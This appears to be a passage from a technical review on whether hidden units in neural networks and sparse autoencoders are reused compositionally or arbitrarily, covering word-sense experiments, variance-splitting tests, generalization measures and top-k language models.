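One study used 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had marked the meaning of each word. It ran the sentences through nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activations of the hidden units at the chosen word. In all nine models, the activations overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. In the largest model, their average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

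To compare models, they divided the difference between these two conditions by the full range of overlap:

R = (O_word − O_meaning) / (O_both − O_neither),

where each O is the average overlap when the sentences share only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. If the word adds an amount a to the overlap and the meaning adds b, then R = (a − b)/(a + b). The value of 0.45 for the largest model then means that the word accounts for about 72% of the added overlap. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so meaning became more important with depth but never overtook the word.

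Much of this effect may come directly from the input. The models' word vectors already had R values between 0.71 and 0.89 before any processing. R rose in the first layer in six of the eight models compared, but in GPT-2 it rose only from 0.713 to 0.735.

Ait Hou and Hwa also found that fewer than 1% of individual units in GPT-2 clearly distinguished two meanings of a word. Among the units that responded most consistently and specifically to a given word, 67% barely distinguished its meanings. A classifier given only these "sense-blind" units identified the meaning 42% of the time, which is near chance, compared with 91% for a classifier given units selected for distinguishing meanings. Both classifiers identified the word about 85% of the time. So did a classifier given randomly chosen units, which suggests that information about the word is spread across the layer.

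The same mixing appears in sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split a network's activations into more readable features. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for ambiguous words blended two meanings, and an autoencoder with four times as many features did about as badly. One feature did not distinguish the meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa describe it as encoding word form. But a feature that responds to 232 words can't encode the form of any one of them, so it is a poor example of the "bank" case.

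They then tested whether the distinction is useful:

| Test | Sense-selective units | All units | Sense-blind units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a word's meaning, GPT-2 | 89.8% | 88.3% | 83.6% |
| Selectivity of an edit to one meaning | 0.540 | 0.519 | 0.512 |

The edits used ROME, which changes what a model has learned by altering the weights of one layer. Restricting the edits to sense-selective units damaged the other meaning less, by a small but statistically significant amount (p = 0.002).

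Switching units off gave a less clear result. When the researchers replaced the activations of units selective for one meaning of a word with their averages, GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and fell by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Doing the same to units selective for the second meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning. Sense-blind units had little effect on either set of sentences. But averaging random units lowered perplexity by 0.64 and 0.32, so the smaller targeted increase, 0.55, is no larger in size than a change random selection can produce.

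In another test, removing 20 directions associated with word form, less than 1% of the total, lowered R from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2. According to the text, same-word overlap rose slightly and synonym overlap fell, which would have widened the gap between them. The reported numbers are consistent only if same-word overlap fell and synonym overlap rose.

The study shows that some apparent polysemanticity comes from shared words, but probably not most of it. About 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic units shared a word, but this figure comes from a data set built from ambiguous words. A correction for word form reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged units in GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa consider this range conservative because the correction covers only the fifty strongest units for each word. The correction also requires sentences whose meanings people have already labelled.

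If a unit does respond to the word "bank", all three criteria support calling the word a component. Its description is short, it applies to new sentences, and representing it is useful for a large language model. The reuse is arbitrary only with respect to meaning, and that arbitrariness comes from English, which spells both meanings the same way. The correct label for the unit is "the word *bank*", since "financial institutions" would be wrong half of the time.

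### Features that occur together

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term incidental interference for cases where features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share space. It contrasts this with structural interference, in which features share space because they are related. In the paper's illustration, rock, paper and scissors are at the corners of a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails are at opposite ends of a separate axis. The five features fit into three dimensions, and only those from the same game overlap.

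Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that features can also benefit from sharing space if they occur together. They trained a small autoencoder on Wikipedia text. Each input covered twenty consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in them. The network had to compress this record into far fewer numbers and then restore it. Its output for word i is

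ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is the vector for the word, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum runs over all other words. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference from the others.

Suppose ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.6 for both "December" and "Christmas", the dot product of their vectors is 0.4, and the constants are zero. If both words are present, each gets the correct output of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If only "December" is present, it gets 0.6 and "Christmas" wrongly gets 0.4. This works well if the words usually appear together, and a negative constant can reduce the false signal when they don't.

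The trained network showed both effects. It could barely restore "Beatles" or the surnames of the band's members when each was the only word in the input, but it explained more than half of their variance in real passages. The surrounding words improved the result for 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months in which people write about them. The circle came from the text, where January appears more often with February and December than with August.

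How much the network relied on such sharing depended on its size and training. With 200 hidden dimensions, words formed clear clusters by subject. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty favors sharing among related words, which needs smaller weights than keeping every word separate and filtering out the interference. At 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

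These results concern directions and apply to individual units only with caution. The autoencoder's hidden layer has no activation function, so it has no privileged basis and its individual units have no special meaning. A top-k layer might use the same unit for "December" and "Christmas" for the same reason, but Prieto and colleagues did not test one.

Suppose a unit responds to words that are common in December. "Christmas season" would be a reasonable label for it, and would also apply to new words like "carols". But the label would fit only loosely, because December has topics unrelated to Christmas and shares topics with neighboring months. The unit's set of words would have no sharp boundary, so whether its reuse is compositional would be a matter of degree.

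Shared geometry can also come from what the task requires. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two American cities lies further north or west. No two cities appeared together more often than chance, yet the network arranged them like a map because the task required it to learn their coordinates. A unit that is more active for northern cities is shared among them because of a common property, but that property varies by degree, with no natural cut-off between cities that have it and cities that don't.

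### A unit for red cars

Whether a unit that is active only for red cars is reused depends on what counts as an item. Among the 64 coloured objects, it is active for only one item, so there is no reuse to classify as compositional or arbitrary. If the items are scenes, the same unit is active for a red car in the rain, a red car at night and a red car beside a house. Its reuse is then compositional, because the red car is a component of each scene, even though "red car" is also a conjunction of a colour and an object.

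Whether a unit for red cars adds anything to separate units for "red" and "car" depends on the data. Elmoznino and colleagues explain that larger data sets justify more specific concepts. For a single picture of a cat, a model benefits from representing edges and textures, but a general concept of a cat is not yet worth representing. With many pictures it is, and with still more, so are individual breeds. Similarly, a unit for red cars can be worth having if red cars are common and have consequences that don't follow from being red or being a car.

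A top-k layer allows only k active units, so it might free a place by leaving the "red" unit inactive when the red-car unit is active. The "red" unit would then respond to every red thing except cars. This rule is still short and extends to new items, but someone who labeled the unit simply "red" would wrongly conclude from its inactivity that a red car wasn't red.

### Settled cases and matters of degree

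The definition settles some of these cases once we state the vocabulary and the level of description. The shuffled unit is arbitrary in terms of colours and objects. The "bank" unit is compositional for words but not for meanings, and the red-car unit is compositional for scenes. People who disagree about such units may be describing different things. When there are exceptions, correlated features or gradual properties, whether a unit is compositional remains a matter of degree under any vocabulary.

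Exceptions can be measured by how much they lengthen the codebook. If only the red car and the blue house exchange code words in the compositional code, the codebook must also specify which two of the 64 items are swapped. There are 2,016 possible pairs, so this adds about 11 bits to the original 32, for a total of about 43. The semi-distributed code, in which each colour and each object has an arbitrary pair of units, has a codebook of about the same length.

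| Code | Bits, given the colours and objects |
|---|---|
| Compositional | 32 |
| Compositional, with two code words exchanged | 43 |
| Semi-distributed | 43 |
| Shuffled | 296 |

Both 43-bit codes are far closer to the compositional code than to the shuffled one, because both build nearly all of their code words from colours and objects. Their individual units, however, are very different. After the exchange, twelve of the sixteen units still have exactly one meaning, and the other four have one exception each. In the semi-distributed code, every unit is used for three or four unrelated colours or objects. A short codebook is therefore good evidence that a layer uses components, but one has to examine the units to find out whether they correspond to those components.

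## Tests that tell the two kinds apart

A useful test must give different results for the compositional and shuffled codes of the 64 coloured objects. Both codes have the same sparsity, number of items per unit and co-activation of units, so the test also needs information about what the inputs contain.

### Measures that miss the difference

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a score for the units of sparse autoencoders that needs no labels. They collect the inputs that activate a unit, compare them two at a time, and average their similarity. If A and B are the sets of units that two inputs activate, the similarity is

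|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of units active for both inputs divided by the number active for at least one. The reasoning is that pictures activating a unit for bird wings usually contain beaks and feathers too, and so have many active units in common. In the 64-item layer, two items that share a unit have one unit in common out of three, so every unit scores ⅓ in both codes.

The score is still useful for natural pictures, whose parts tend to occur together. For autoencoders trained on the image model DINOv3, the score's correlation with a measure of image similarity was above 0.75 in most settings. But the score can't detect a component that combines freely with others, as colours do here.

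A linear probe does use labels, but it succeeds too easily. It detects "red" even in the local code, which in Olah's view has no "red" feature. It also succeeds on arbitrary codes in wide layers. If 64 items get random code words of eight units out of 8,192, the code words hardly overlap, so a probe can detect the eight red items by adding up their units. It can detect any other set of eight items equally well.

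Looking only at a unit's strongest examples can hide its weaker uses. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for the eight red things and 0.4 for the seven boats that aren't red. Its eight strongest examples are all red, so "red" looks like a complete label. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a related case. Before the activation function, one unit's highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur at speech verbs such as "whispered", while its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly at "is" and "are". The activation function reduces strongly negative values to almost zero, so ignoring the lowest values matters less for describing the unit's output than for explaining what drives it.

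### Splitting a unit's variance

The most direct test of a single unit asks how much of its variation depends on colour alone, on the object alone, and on how the two go together. For colour c and object o, write the unit's activation as

a(c, o) = m + A_c + B_o + R_co,

where m is the average over all 64 items, A_c is the difference between m and the average for colour c, B_o is the same for object o, and R_co is whatever remains. Statisticians call A and B main effects and R the interaction. Because each colour occurs once with each object, the variance splits exactly into three shares. The share for colour is

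S_colour = (⅛ Σ A_c²) / Var(a).

For an on-off unit that serves eight of the 64 items, S_colour is the fraction of the 28 pairs among those eight items that have the same colour. The unit for "red" therefore scores 100%. In the shuffled code, any two of a unit's items have a 7 in 63 chance of sharing a colour and the same chance of being the same kind of object, so the two main effects together account for an average of 14/63, or about 22%, of a unit's variance.

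A score of 22% is therefore no evidence that a unit encodes a component. To find out what scores chance would produce in a real layer, a researcher can randomly reassign the item names to the rows of the activation table and compute the score again. Repeating this a thousand times gives a shuffled baseline, a range of chance scores to compare with the real one. Because each row stays intact, shuffling the names preserves sparsity, the load on each unit and every pattern of co-activation, and changes only how the activations relate to content.

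In the 64-item example, the combined share of the main effects has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across shuffles. Testing many units requires a stricter threshold than testing one. If one shuffle in a thousand exceeds the threshold, about eight units in a layer of 8,192 will exceed it even when none encodes a component.

The split gives the following results for several units from earlier examples:

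| What activates the unit | Colour | Object | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Red, yellow and green things (semi-distributed code) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Seven red things and a blue house | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Red things and boats | 47% | 47% | 7% |
| Eight items from a shuffle, on average | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| Red cars only | 11% | 11% | 78% |

The table also shows how the test can mislead. A unit for red, yellow and green scores perfectly on colour even though the code groups those colours arbitrarily, so one also has to check how many colours activate it. The unit for red things and boats is polysemantic, but adding the two main effects together would give it 93%. A unit that is active only for red cars gets the same shares as an average shuffled unit, but they can be distinguished by counting the items that activate them, since the shuffled unit is active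 for eight unrelated items.

Natural text is also difficult to use because its properties don't occur in balanced combinations. If most red things in a text are wine, a unit could equally be responding to the colour or the drink, and the variance in its response can't be divided uniquely between them. Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison of word forms and meanings, described earlier, is a factorial test that avoids some of this problem by choosing sentences for each combination.

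Comparing many units can show how a layer is organised. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, describe plotting each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to each variable. If neurons specialise in single variables, the points cluster along the axes. Neurons that respond to random mixtures of variables instead form one round cloud, which is a baseline for judging whether apparent clusters are real.

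### Reading a familiar colour on a new object

The next test checks whether a layer represents a colour in the same way across different objects. An experimenter fits a linear readout to identify the colour of cars, houses, cups and other objects, but not boats, and then uses it on boats. With eight colours, guessing gives 12.5% accuracy.

In the compositional code, the readout identifies all eight colours of boat correctly, because the colour units are the same for every object. In the shuffled code, its accuracy averages 12.5%, which is chance. An ordinary probe succeeds on the local code, but the readout's accuracy also drops to chance there, because the units for boats were never active during its training.

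Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measure cross-condition generalization performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They train a linear classifier to separate two groups of conditions, using only some of the conditions in each group, and test it on the others. The score is the average accuracy over all ways of choosing the training conditions. Ordinary cross-validation is a weaker test because it uses new measurements from conditions the classifier has already seen.

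Bernardi and colleagues used the measure on 1,378 neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct response depended on which of two contexts applied. The contexts switched without warning, and only some correct responses earned a reward. Context, action and reward gave eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. The researchers tested all 35, so they didn't have to guess which grouping mattered.

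Just after an image appeared, a classifier could identify the context with about 90% accuracy from neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, but it performed at chance on conditions left out of its training. The neurons carried information about context, but not in a form that transferred across conditions. Just before the image appeared, the representation of context transferred in all three areas studied.

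The same paper includes a test on an artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The network learned to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even, and by whether they were larger than 4. In the second hidden layer, a classifier could separate the digits almost perfectly under any of the 35 ways to split them into two groups of four. But it generalized to held-out digits better than chance only for the two groupings the network had learned. "Even" had become a shared component because the task required it, although even digits have no visible shape in common.

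It is less clear how closely the measure tracks behaviour. Generalization for context was significantly lower when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and just under 0.07 in the other two areas. The average drops in ordinary decoding, between 0.05 and 0.07, were not much smaller, but they were much less certain and not significant.

Bernardi and colleagues also define a parallelism score, which measures whether the same change of property moves the activations in the same direction each time. Pair each condition pᵢ in one group with a condition qᵢ in the other, and write f(p) for the average activations in condition p. Each pair gives a direction

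vᵢ = (f(pᵢ) − f(qᵢ)) / ‖f(pᵢ) − f(qᵢ)‖.

The score is the average of vᵢ · vⱼ over all pairs of directions, using the pairing of items that gives the highest average. In the compositional code, changing red to blue turns unit 1 off and unit 5 on for every object, so the score is 1. In the shuffled code, pairing items by object gives an average of zero. Taking the best of many pairings raises the score even for random data, so we must also use the best pairing for the shuffled baseline.

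Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, extended the score to properties with more than two values. Each of their 64 tasks combined one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules. In brain scans of people performing the tasks, the areas that scored above a baseline of 1,000 shuffles averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. The directions in these areas were far from parallel, but more consistent than chance. In small networks that the team trained, practice on simpler tasks with one or two rules raised the score in the hidden layers.

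High parallelism doesn't guarantee generalization, because the two groups may lie much closer together in the test conditions than in the training conditions, or noise may tilt the classifier. Both measures also assess the code, not what the network was trained on. Boats are new to the readout, but the network may have trained on them many times.

A poor result on held-out items can come from the readout as well as the layer. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, describe a "memorization leak". Suppose a layer has units for "red" and "car" and also units for the combination "red car". A readout trained on red cars spreads its weights over all of them, but the combination units are of no use for a red boat. In a task where the correct answer is the sum of one hidden value for each of two components, the predictions for new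 combinations shrink by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here S measures how strongly the layer represents each single component, up to a maximum of ½, and p is the number of values of each component that appear with every partner in training. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, the predictions are only two-thirds of the correct values, even though the layer contains both components. Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar shrinkage in trained image networks. A tester can address this by training the readout on more combinations and checking whether its errors reflect consistent shrinkage or guessing.

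### Comparing and rebuilding code words

Another approach compares the items with their code words without fitting a readout for a particular colour. Topographic similarity, which Brighton and Kirby introduced in 2006, is the correlation between two sets of distances:

r = corr(d(x, y), δ(f(x), f(y))),

where d(x, y) is the number of components in which items x and y differ, f(x) is the code word of x, and δ is the distance between two code words. The correlation runs over every pair of items.

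In the compositional code, items that differ in one component differ in two unit positions, and items that differ in both components differ in four, so the correlation between the number of differing components and the number of differing positions is 1. In the shuffled code, this correlation averages zero and is rarely more than 0.05 away from it.

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposes a more explicit test called tree reconstruction error. The "tree" describes how an item breaks down into components, which for a red car is just "red" and "car". The method gives each component a vector, adds the vectors for each item, and adjusts them until the sums come as close as possible to the item's real activations. For the coloured objects, the error is

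TRE = (1/64) Σ δ(f(x), η_colour + η_object),

where the two η vectors are the best ones for the colour and object of x. With squared distance, the compositional code has an error of zero. The shuffled code has an average error of about 1.36, out of a total variance of 1.75. This is the same 49/63 that the variance split assigned to the interaction, now summed over the 16 units.

Reconstruction error is hard to interpret on its own because some representations are easier to rebuild than others. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the error for real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. A ratio of 0 means that the real attributes rebuild the representation perfectly, and a ratio of 1 means that they do no better than random ones.

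Reconstruction error and topographic similarity can give different results. In the semi-distributed code, where every colour and every object has an arbitrary pair of units, the error is zero because the vectors rebuild every code word. But if the objects use the same pairs as the colours, topographic similarity is only about 0.66. Red and green share a unit while red and orange don't, so pairs of items that differ only in colour can be different distances apart. Arbitrary code words for the components can therefore lower topographic similarity without affecting reconstruction error.

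Andreas's method also gives an error for each item, which can locate exceptions in a mostly compositional code. In a test on two-word phrases, "application form" and "polo shirt" were among the easiest to rebuild from their words, and "lip service" and "nest egg" were among the hardest. The errors correlated modestly (−0.34) with human judgements of how far a phrase's meaning follows from its words.

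Andreas proves that reconstruction error is zero for any code if the rule for combining components can be anything, provided that each item has a unique description. For the shuffled code, the rule could list the code word for every pair of colour and object. The researcher therefore has to restrict the rule in advance, for example to addition.

A layer that responds identically to every item also has an error of zero, so a low error is informative only if the code words also distinguish the items. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate about objects and found that languages with low errors had smaller gaps in success between familiar and new objects, but also lower success overall. Many of these languages were trivial, such as those that used the same message every time.

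### Switching a unit in many contexts

The tests so far look at what activates units. An intervention tests what a unit does, and repeating it with different items shows whether the unit always does the same thing. Let g(x) be the network's output for item x, and gᵤ(x) its output after a researcher changes unit u. The effect is

Δ(x) = gᵤ(x) − g(x),

and one way to measure consistency is to average the cosine between Δ(x) and Δ(y) over pairs of items. A cosine of 1 means that the two effects have the same direction.

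Suppose a later layer names the colour and object of each item, with one output for each of the sixteen names. Replacing unit 1 with unit 5 in the compositional code has a consistency of 1, because it changes every red item to blue. Replacing unit 4 with unit 1 in the shuffled code has an average consistency of zero.

The result depends on where the researcher measures a unit's effect. Korznikov and colleagues use a layer that adds up one fixed vector per active unit. Switching a unit on therefore always changes the layer's output in the same direction, even if the code words are arbitrary. The researcher can find out whether the effect depends on the other active units only by measuring it after later, non-linear steps.

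If a researcher lowers a unit's sum before applying the top-k rule, a different unit takes its place among the winners, and the experiment changes two units at once. To test one unit, the researcher has to change its activation after applying the rule and leave the other winners unchanged.

Existing experiments are usually narrower than the consistency test. Lowering Korznikov and colleagues' hunger unit while the model continued "Jack was hungry" shows what the unit does in that sentence, but the consistency test would require many other sentences about hunger. Filus and Pokuciński removed the autoencoder units that mattered most for recognising a class of images and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. The drop shows how strongly the units affect that class, but not whether each unit has the same effect wherever it is active.

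A unit can have inconsistent effects even if its code words are compositional, because a later layer might use "red" to predict "stop" after a traffic light and "Burgundy" after a glass of wine. The test is most useful on tasks where the component should affect the output in the same way every time, such as naming the colour.

### Widening the layer

If a layer shares units arbitrarily because it has too few of them, a wider layer should need less sharing. A possible test is to train the same network at several widths, keeping k fixed, and count how many unrelated features activate each unit. This test is inferred from the sharing count Mk/n and is not an established procedure.

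For the 64 items with k = 2, a layer of 128 units can give every item its own pair, so arbitrary sharing becomes unnecessary at that width. If scarcity is the only reason for sharing, the average number of unrelated items per unit should fall in proportion to 1/n. A compositional layer could keep using the same sixteen units at any width, with the "red" unit still active for all eight red things.

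Korznikov and colleagues trained models over a grid of widths and values of k, the kind of set-up this test needs. Prediction error fell steadily as the layers grew wider. The proportion of dead units was negligible up to about 4,096 units per layer but rose in wider layers with small k. Some of the units added by widening a layer may therefore be unusable, so the comparison should count only live units.

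Neither result of the width test would be conclusive. Training might keep an arbitrary code in a wide layer because the code works well enough. Compositional sharing might also disappear, because a small k favors units for whole combinations such as "red car" once there is room for them. The "red" unit would then be active for fewer items even though its sharing was not arbitrary.

Interpreting a change in sharing requires knowing which features originally shared the unit. For example, the blended word meanings that Ait Hou and Hwa found in autoencoders persisted in a wider autoencoder. If those features encode the word itself, there is no reason to expect extra width to remove the sharing.

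### Why the population tests are not enough

Reading colours on a new object, rebuilding code words and measuring topographic similarity all test the layer as a whole. A layer can pass all three even if a person couldn't interpret any of its units. Ostojic and Fusi explain why with a table that has one row per neuron and one column per condition. Population tests compare columns, while single-neuron tests examine rows. Rotating the activations preserves the distances between columns but changes what each row responds to.

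A layer with random weights provides an extreme example. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs, measured as

K(x, y) = f(x) · f(y),

depends only on how many components they have in common. They prove that if the input has this property, a network with random weights preserves it in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, the similarity of two inputs after the random layer depends only on how similar they were before it.

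Suppose the compositional code for the coloured objects feeds into a layer of ReLU units with random weights. Each unit computes ReLU(w_c + w_o), where w_c is its weight for the item's colour and w_o is its weight for the object. The unit is active for about half of the items, and its activations across the items depend on eight arbitrary colour weights and eight arbitrary object weights. The layer's response to a red boat is still more similar to its response to a red car than to a blue car, so a readout trained on other objects can identify the boat's colour.

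The population tests give the following results for five codes:

| Code | Colour of a new object read correctly | Topographic similarity | Reconstruction error, relative to a shuffle | One component per unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 100% | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Compositional, then rotated | 100% | 1 | 0 | No |
| Semi-distributed | 100% | 0.66 | 0 | No |
| Very wide random layer | 100% | 1 | about 0.16 | No |
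| Shuffled | 12.5% | 0 | 1 | No |

The figures for the random layer assume normally distributed weights and infinite width. Pooled over the layer's units, the main effects of colour and object together account for about 87% of the variance, with half of that share from each. A researcher using the variance split would therefore identify these units only by looking at the two effects separately. If the threshold is raised so that each unit is active for about an eighth of the items, the combined share falls to about 60%. Random weights are thus much less arbitrary than a shuffled codebook, but their units are still not readable.

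The proof doesn't cover a top-k rule with a fixed k in an infinitely wide layer. If the layer instead keeps a fixed fraction of its units, the threshold should become almost the same for every coloured object as the width grows, so that the rule acts on each unit separately. The argument should then carry over, but this is an inference, and it would hold only approximately in a finite layer.

Depth can also remove the benefit. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that as random ReLU networks become deeper, they come to encode only the full combination of components. All pairs of different items then look almost equally similar, and the network behaves like a lookup table. The network still satisfies their definition of compositional structure, but a colour readout no longer transfers to new objects.

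Researchers therefore need to read the results for units and populations together:

| Units encode single components? | Population passes? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compositional reuse, with components that can be read from units |
| No | Yes | Components exist, but as directions or groups of units |
| Yes | No | Some readable units in a layer that otherwise encodes combinations, or a failed readout |
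| No | No | An arbitrary code, a separate code for each combination, or the wrong choice of components |

In brains, individual neurons often respond to a mix of variables while the population as a whole still supports generalization. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 neurons while people steered a figure on a screen to catch moving prey. Many neurons tracked the positions of both the person's own figure and the prey, usually with a different map for each. The researchers found no separate groups of neurons for the two, yet a linear decoder trained on the positions of one figure could read those of another. Bernardi and colleagues also rarely found neurons that responded to only one variable.

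Single-unit and population results can also change together but differ in strength. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons' preferences between two contexts were at first not reliably correlated across two pairs of colours (r = −0.15). After learning, they were moderately correlated (r = 0.37), and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked reliably on the other. A correlation of 0.37 leaves most of the variation between neurons unexplained, so the population had become much more consistent than the individual neurons.

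If individual units pass but the population doesn't, the first step is to retest the units on fresh inputs, since they may have passed by chance. If they pass again, fitting the colour readout to those units alone shows whether the other units distorted the original fit. If both levels fail, the conclusion applies only to the components tested, because a layer could fail for colours and objects but pass for prices.

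### When nobody knows the components

The coloured objects were designed from known components, but nobody has a list of components for a language model trained on ordinary text. Andreas restricts the use of reconstruction error to inputs whose structure is known, and notes that without this knowledge the method would have to discover the components and test them at the same time.

The simplest solution is to create inputs with known components. A researcher could write sentences that combine each of eight colours with each of eight objects, and record the hidden units at the object's name. Because the combinations are balanced, the variance split is exact and the shuffled baseline is easy to compute. Writing several sentences for each combination would guard against units that respond to the wording. However, the results apply only to the chosen components, which may not be the ones the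 model uses most.

Syntax trees can divide phrases into parts without a list of what the parts mean. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) uses them to split a phrase in two, then fits a function that predicts the language model's representation of the phrase from its representations of the two parts. This covers far more phrases than anyone could write by hand. It tests whether the whole can be predicted from its parts, but doesn't show which property of a part a particular unit encodes. The function has to be simple for the same reason that reconstruction error needs a restricted rule.

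Testing every possible grouping, as Bernardi and colleagues did, avoids the need to choose components but works only for small sets. Eight conditions have 35 divisions into equal halves, while 64 items have about 9 × 10¹⁷. For larger sets, a person or a language model can examine inputs from the whole range of a unit's activations and propose a component. The proposal can then be tested on new sentences that combine the component with unrelated properties. If the proposed component is "red", these sentences should include red things absent from the original examples and things of other colours that resemble those examples.

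A label should be tested on different inputs from the ones that suggested it, because any set of examples will fit some description. To measure this risk, one can randomly reassign the activations to the inputs and run the entire search again. If the search finds nearly as many convincing labels in the shuffled data as in the original, the labels are no evidence of compositional reuse.

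## What trained networks show

Most experiments on trained networks measure how easily someone can label a unit or how strongly the unit affects an output. Few compare inputs in a way that could distinguish compositional from arbitrary reuse. The clearest case of arbitrary reuse comes from ordinary language models, while the top-k models provide most of the evidence for readable units.

### Several units for "social security"

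A language model reads "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for units that detect such phrases in seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a few units. For each of 21 phrases, the probe had to distinguish the phrase from word pairs that contained only one of its two words.

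Many single units passed this test almost perfectly. But when the researchers ran the models on a broader collection of text, the same units also responded to many unrelated phrases. One unit in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who labelled it from those examples would have missed both English phrases.

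Gurnee and colleagues could detect the phrase "social security" by adding the activations of three units from the same layer. Each unit responds more to the whole phrase than to either word without the other, but responds at least as strongly to some other phrases. Those other phrases differ from unit to unit, so only "social security" produces a high total. Together, the three units work like a code word in feature channel coding.

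Each unit seems to be reused arbitrarily, judging by the phrases that activate it. The code word for "social security" also doesn't seem to be built from components for "social" and "security", because the units mostly don't respond to the words when they occur apart. This suits a phrase whose meaning doesn't follow from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that only one two-token phrase can end at any position in a text. A layer gains most from arbitrary code words when the phrases they represent never occur at the same position, as is the case here.

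A probe may need three units whether the code is compositional or arbitrary. For example, a model might recognise a living female footballer from one unit for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe restricted to one unit would then do badly and a probe with three would do well, as with "social security". Distinguishing a compositional code from an arbitrary one requires checking what else activates each unit, as the researchers did for the compound words.

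The same models also have units that seem to have a single meaning. Some are active throughout French text, Go code, or US patent office documents. Setting the French unit to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, and hardly affected other text. Text on almost any subject can be in French, so the French unit is reused compositionally. One network can therefore contain both kinds of reuse. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they can't prove that any unit has only one meaning, since a rare second meaning might not appear even in a large sample. The French unit, for example, also responds to French names in other languages.

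### Labelling units under a top-k rule

The Pythia models have no top-k rule. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether such a rule makes units easier to label. They trained five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They then scored 100 randomly chosen units per model with AutoInterp, a labelling test in which a language model describes a unit and then uses the description to sort new passages.

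| Model | Units per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 0.500 | |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the top-k model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the top-k model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Top-k, 8 units active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The top-k units are much easier to label than those of the dense model with the same width, whose layer has the usual ReLU but no limit on the number of active units. Extra width alone therefore can't explain the gain.

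A high score shows that a short description predicts a unit's activity fairly well, but the unit can still have unrelated meanings. The test draws the ten active passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the unit. Suppose half of a unit's active inputs concern loud noises and have an activation of 1, while the other half have nothing to do with noise and have an activation of 0.2. The second half would make up 0.2/1.2, or a sixth, of the active passages. A description that mentions only loud noises would get five sixths of the active passages right and could get all the silent ones right, for a score of about 0.92. This is above the model's average, although the description misses half of the inputs that activate the unit.

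The score also can't distinguish a unit that represents a component from one that represents a combination. Suppose a unit responds only to red cars, but its description says "cars". The ten silent passages rarely contain a car, so the wrong description sorts them almost as well as the right one. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) has a similar limitation, because it prompts a language model for neutral sentences on a "completely unrelated topic", which are easy to reject. Testing whether a unit stands for "car" or "red car" would require silent passages about blue cars.

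Korznikov and colleagues examined 20 random units by hand and found a specific concept for each. Several of these concepts are combinations, such as "listen" in phrases like "did not listen", "from" in phrases like "tired from playing", and "being" when a character's behaviour changes, as in "being naughty". Others are broader, such as positive adjectives or stones and crystals. All of these units are active in many different stories, so their reuse is compositional if the items are stories. But a unit for "tired from" resembles the red-car unit more than the "red" unit. One would expect units like this if a layer with only eight places per input merges components to save places.

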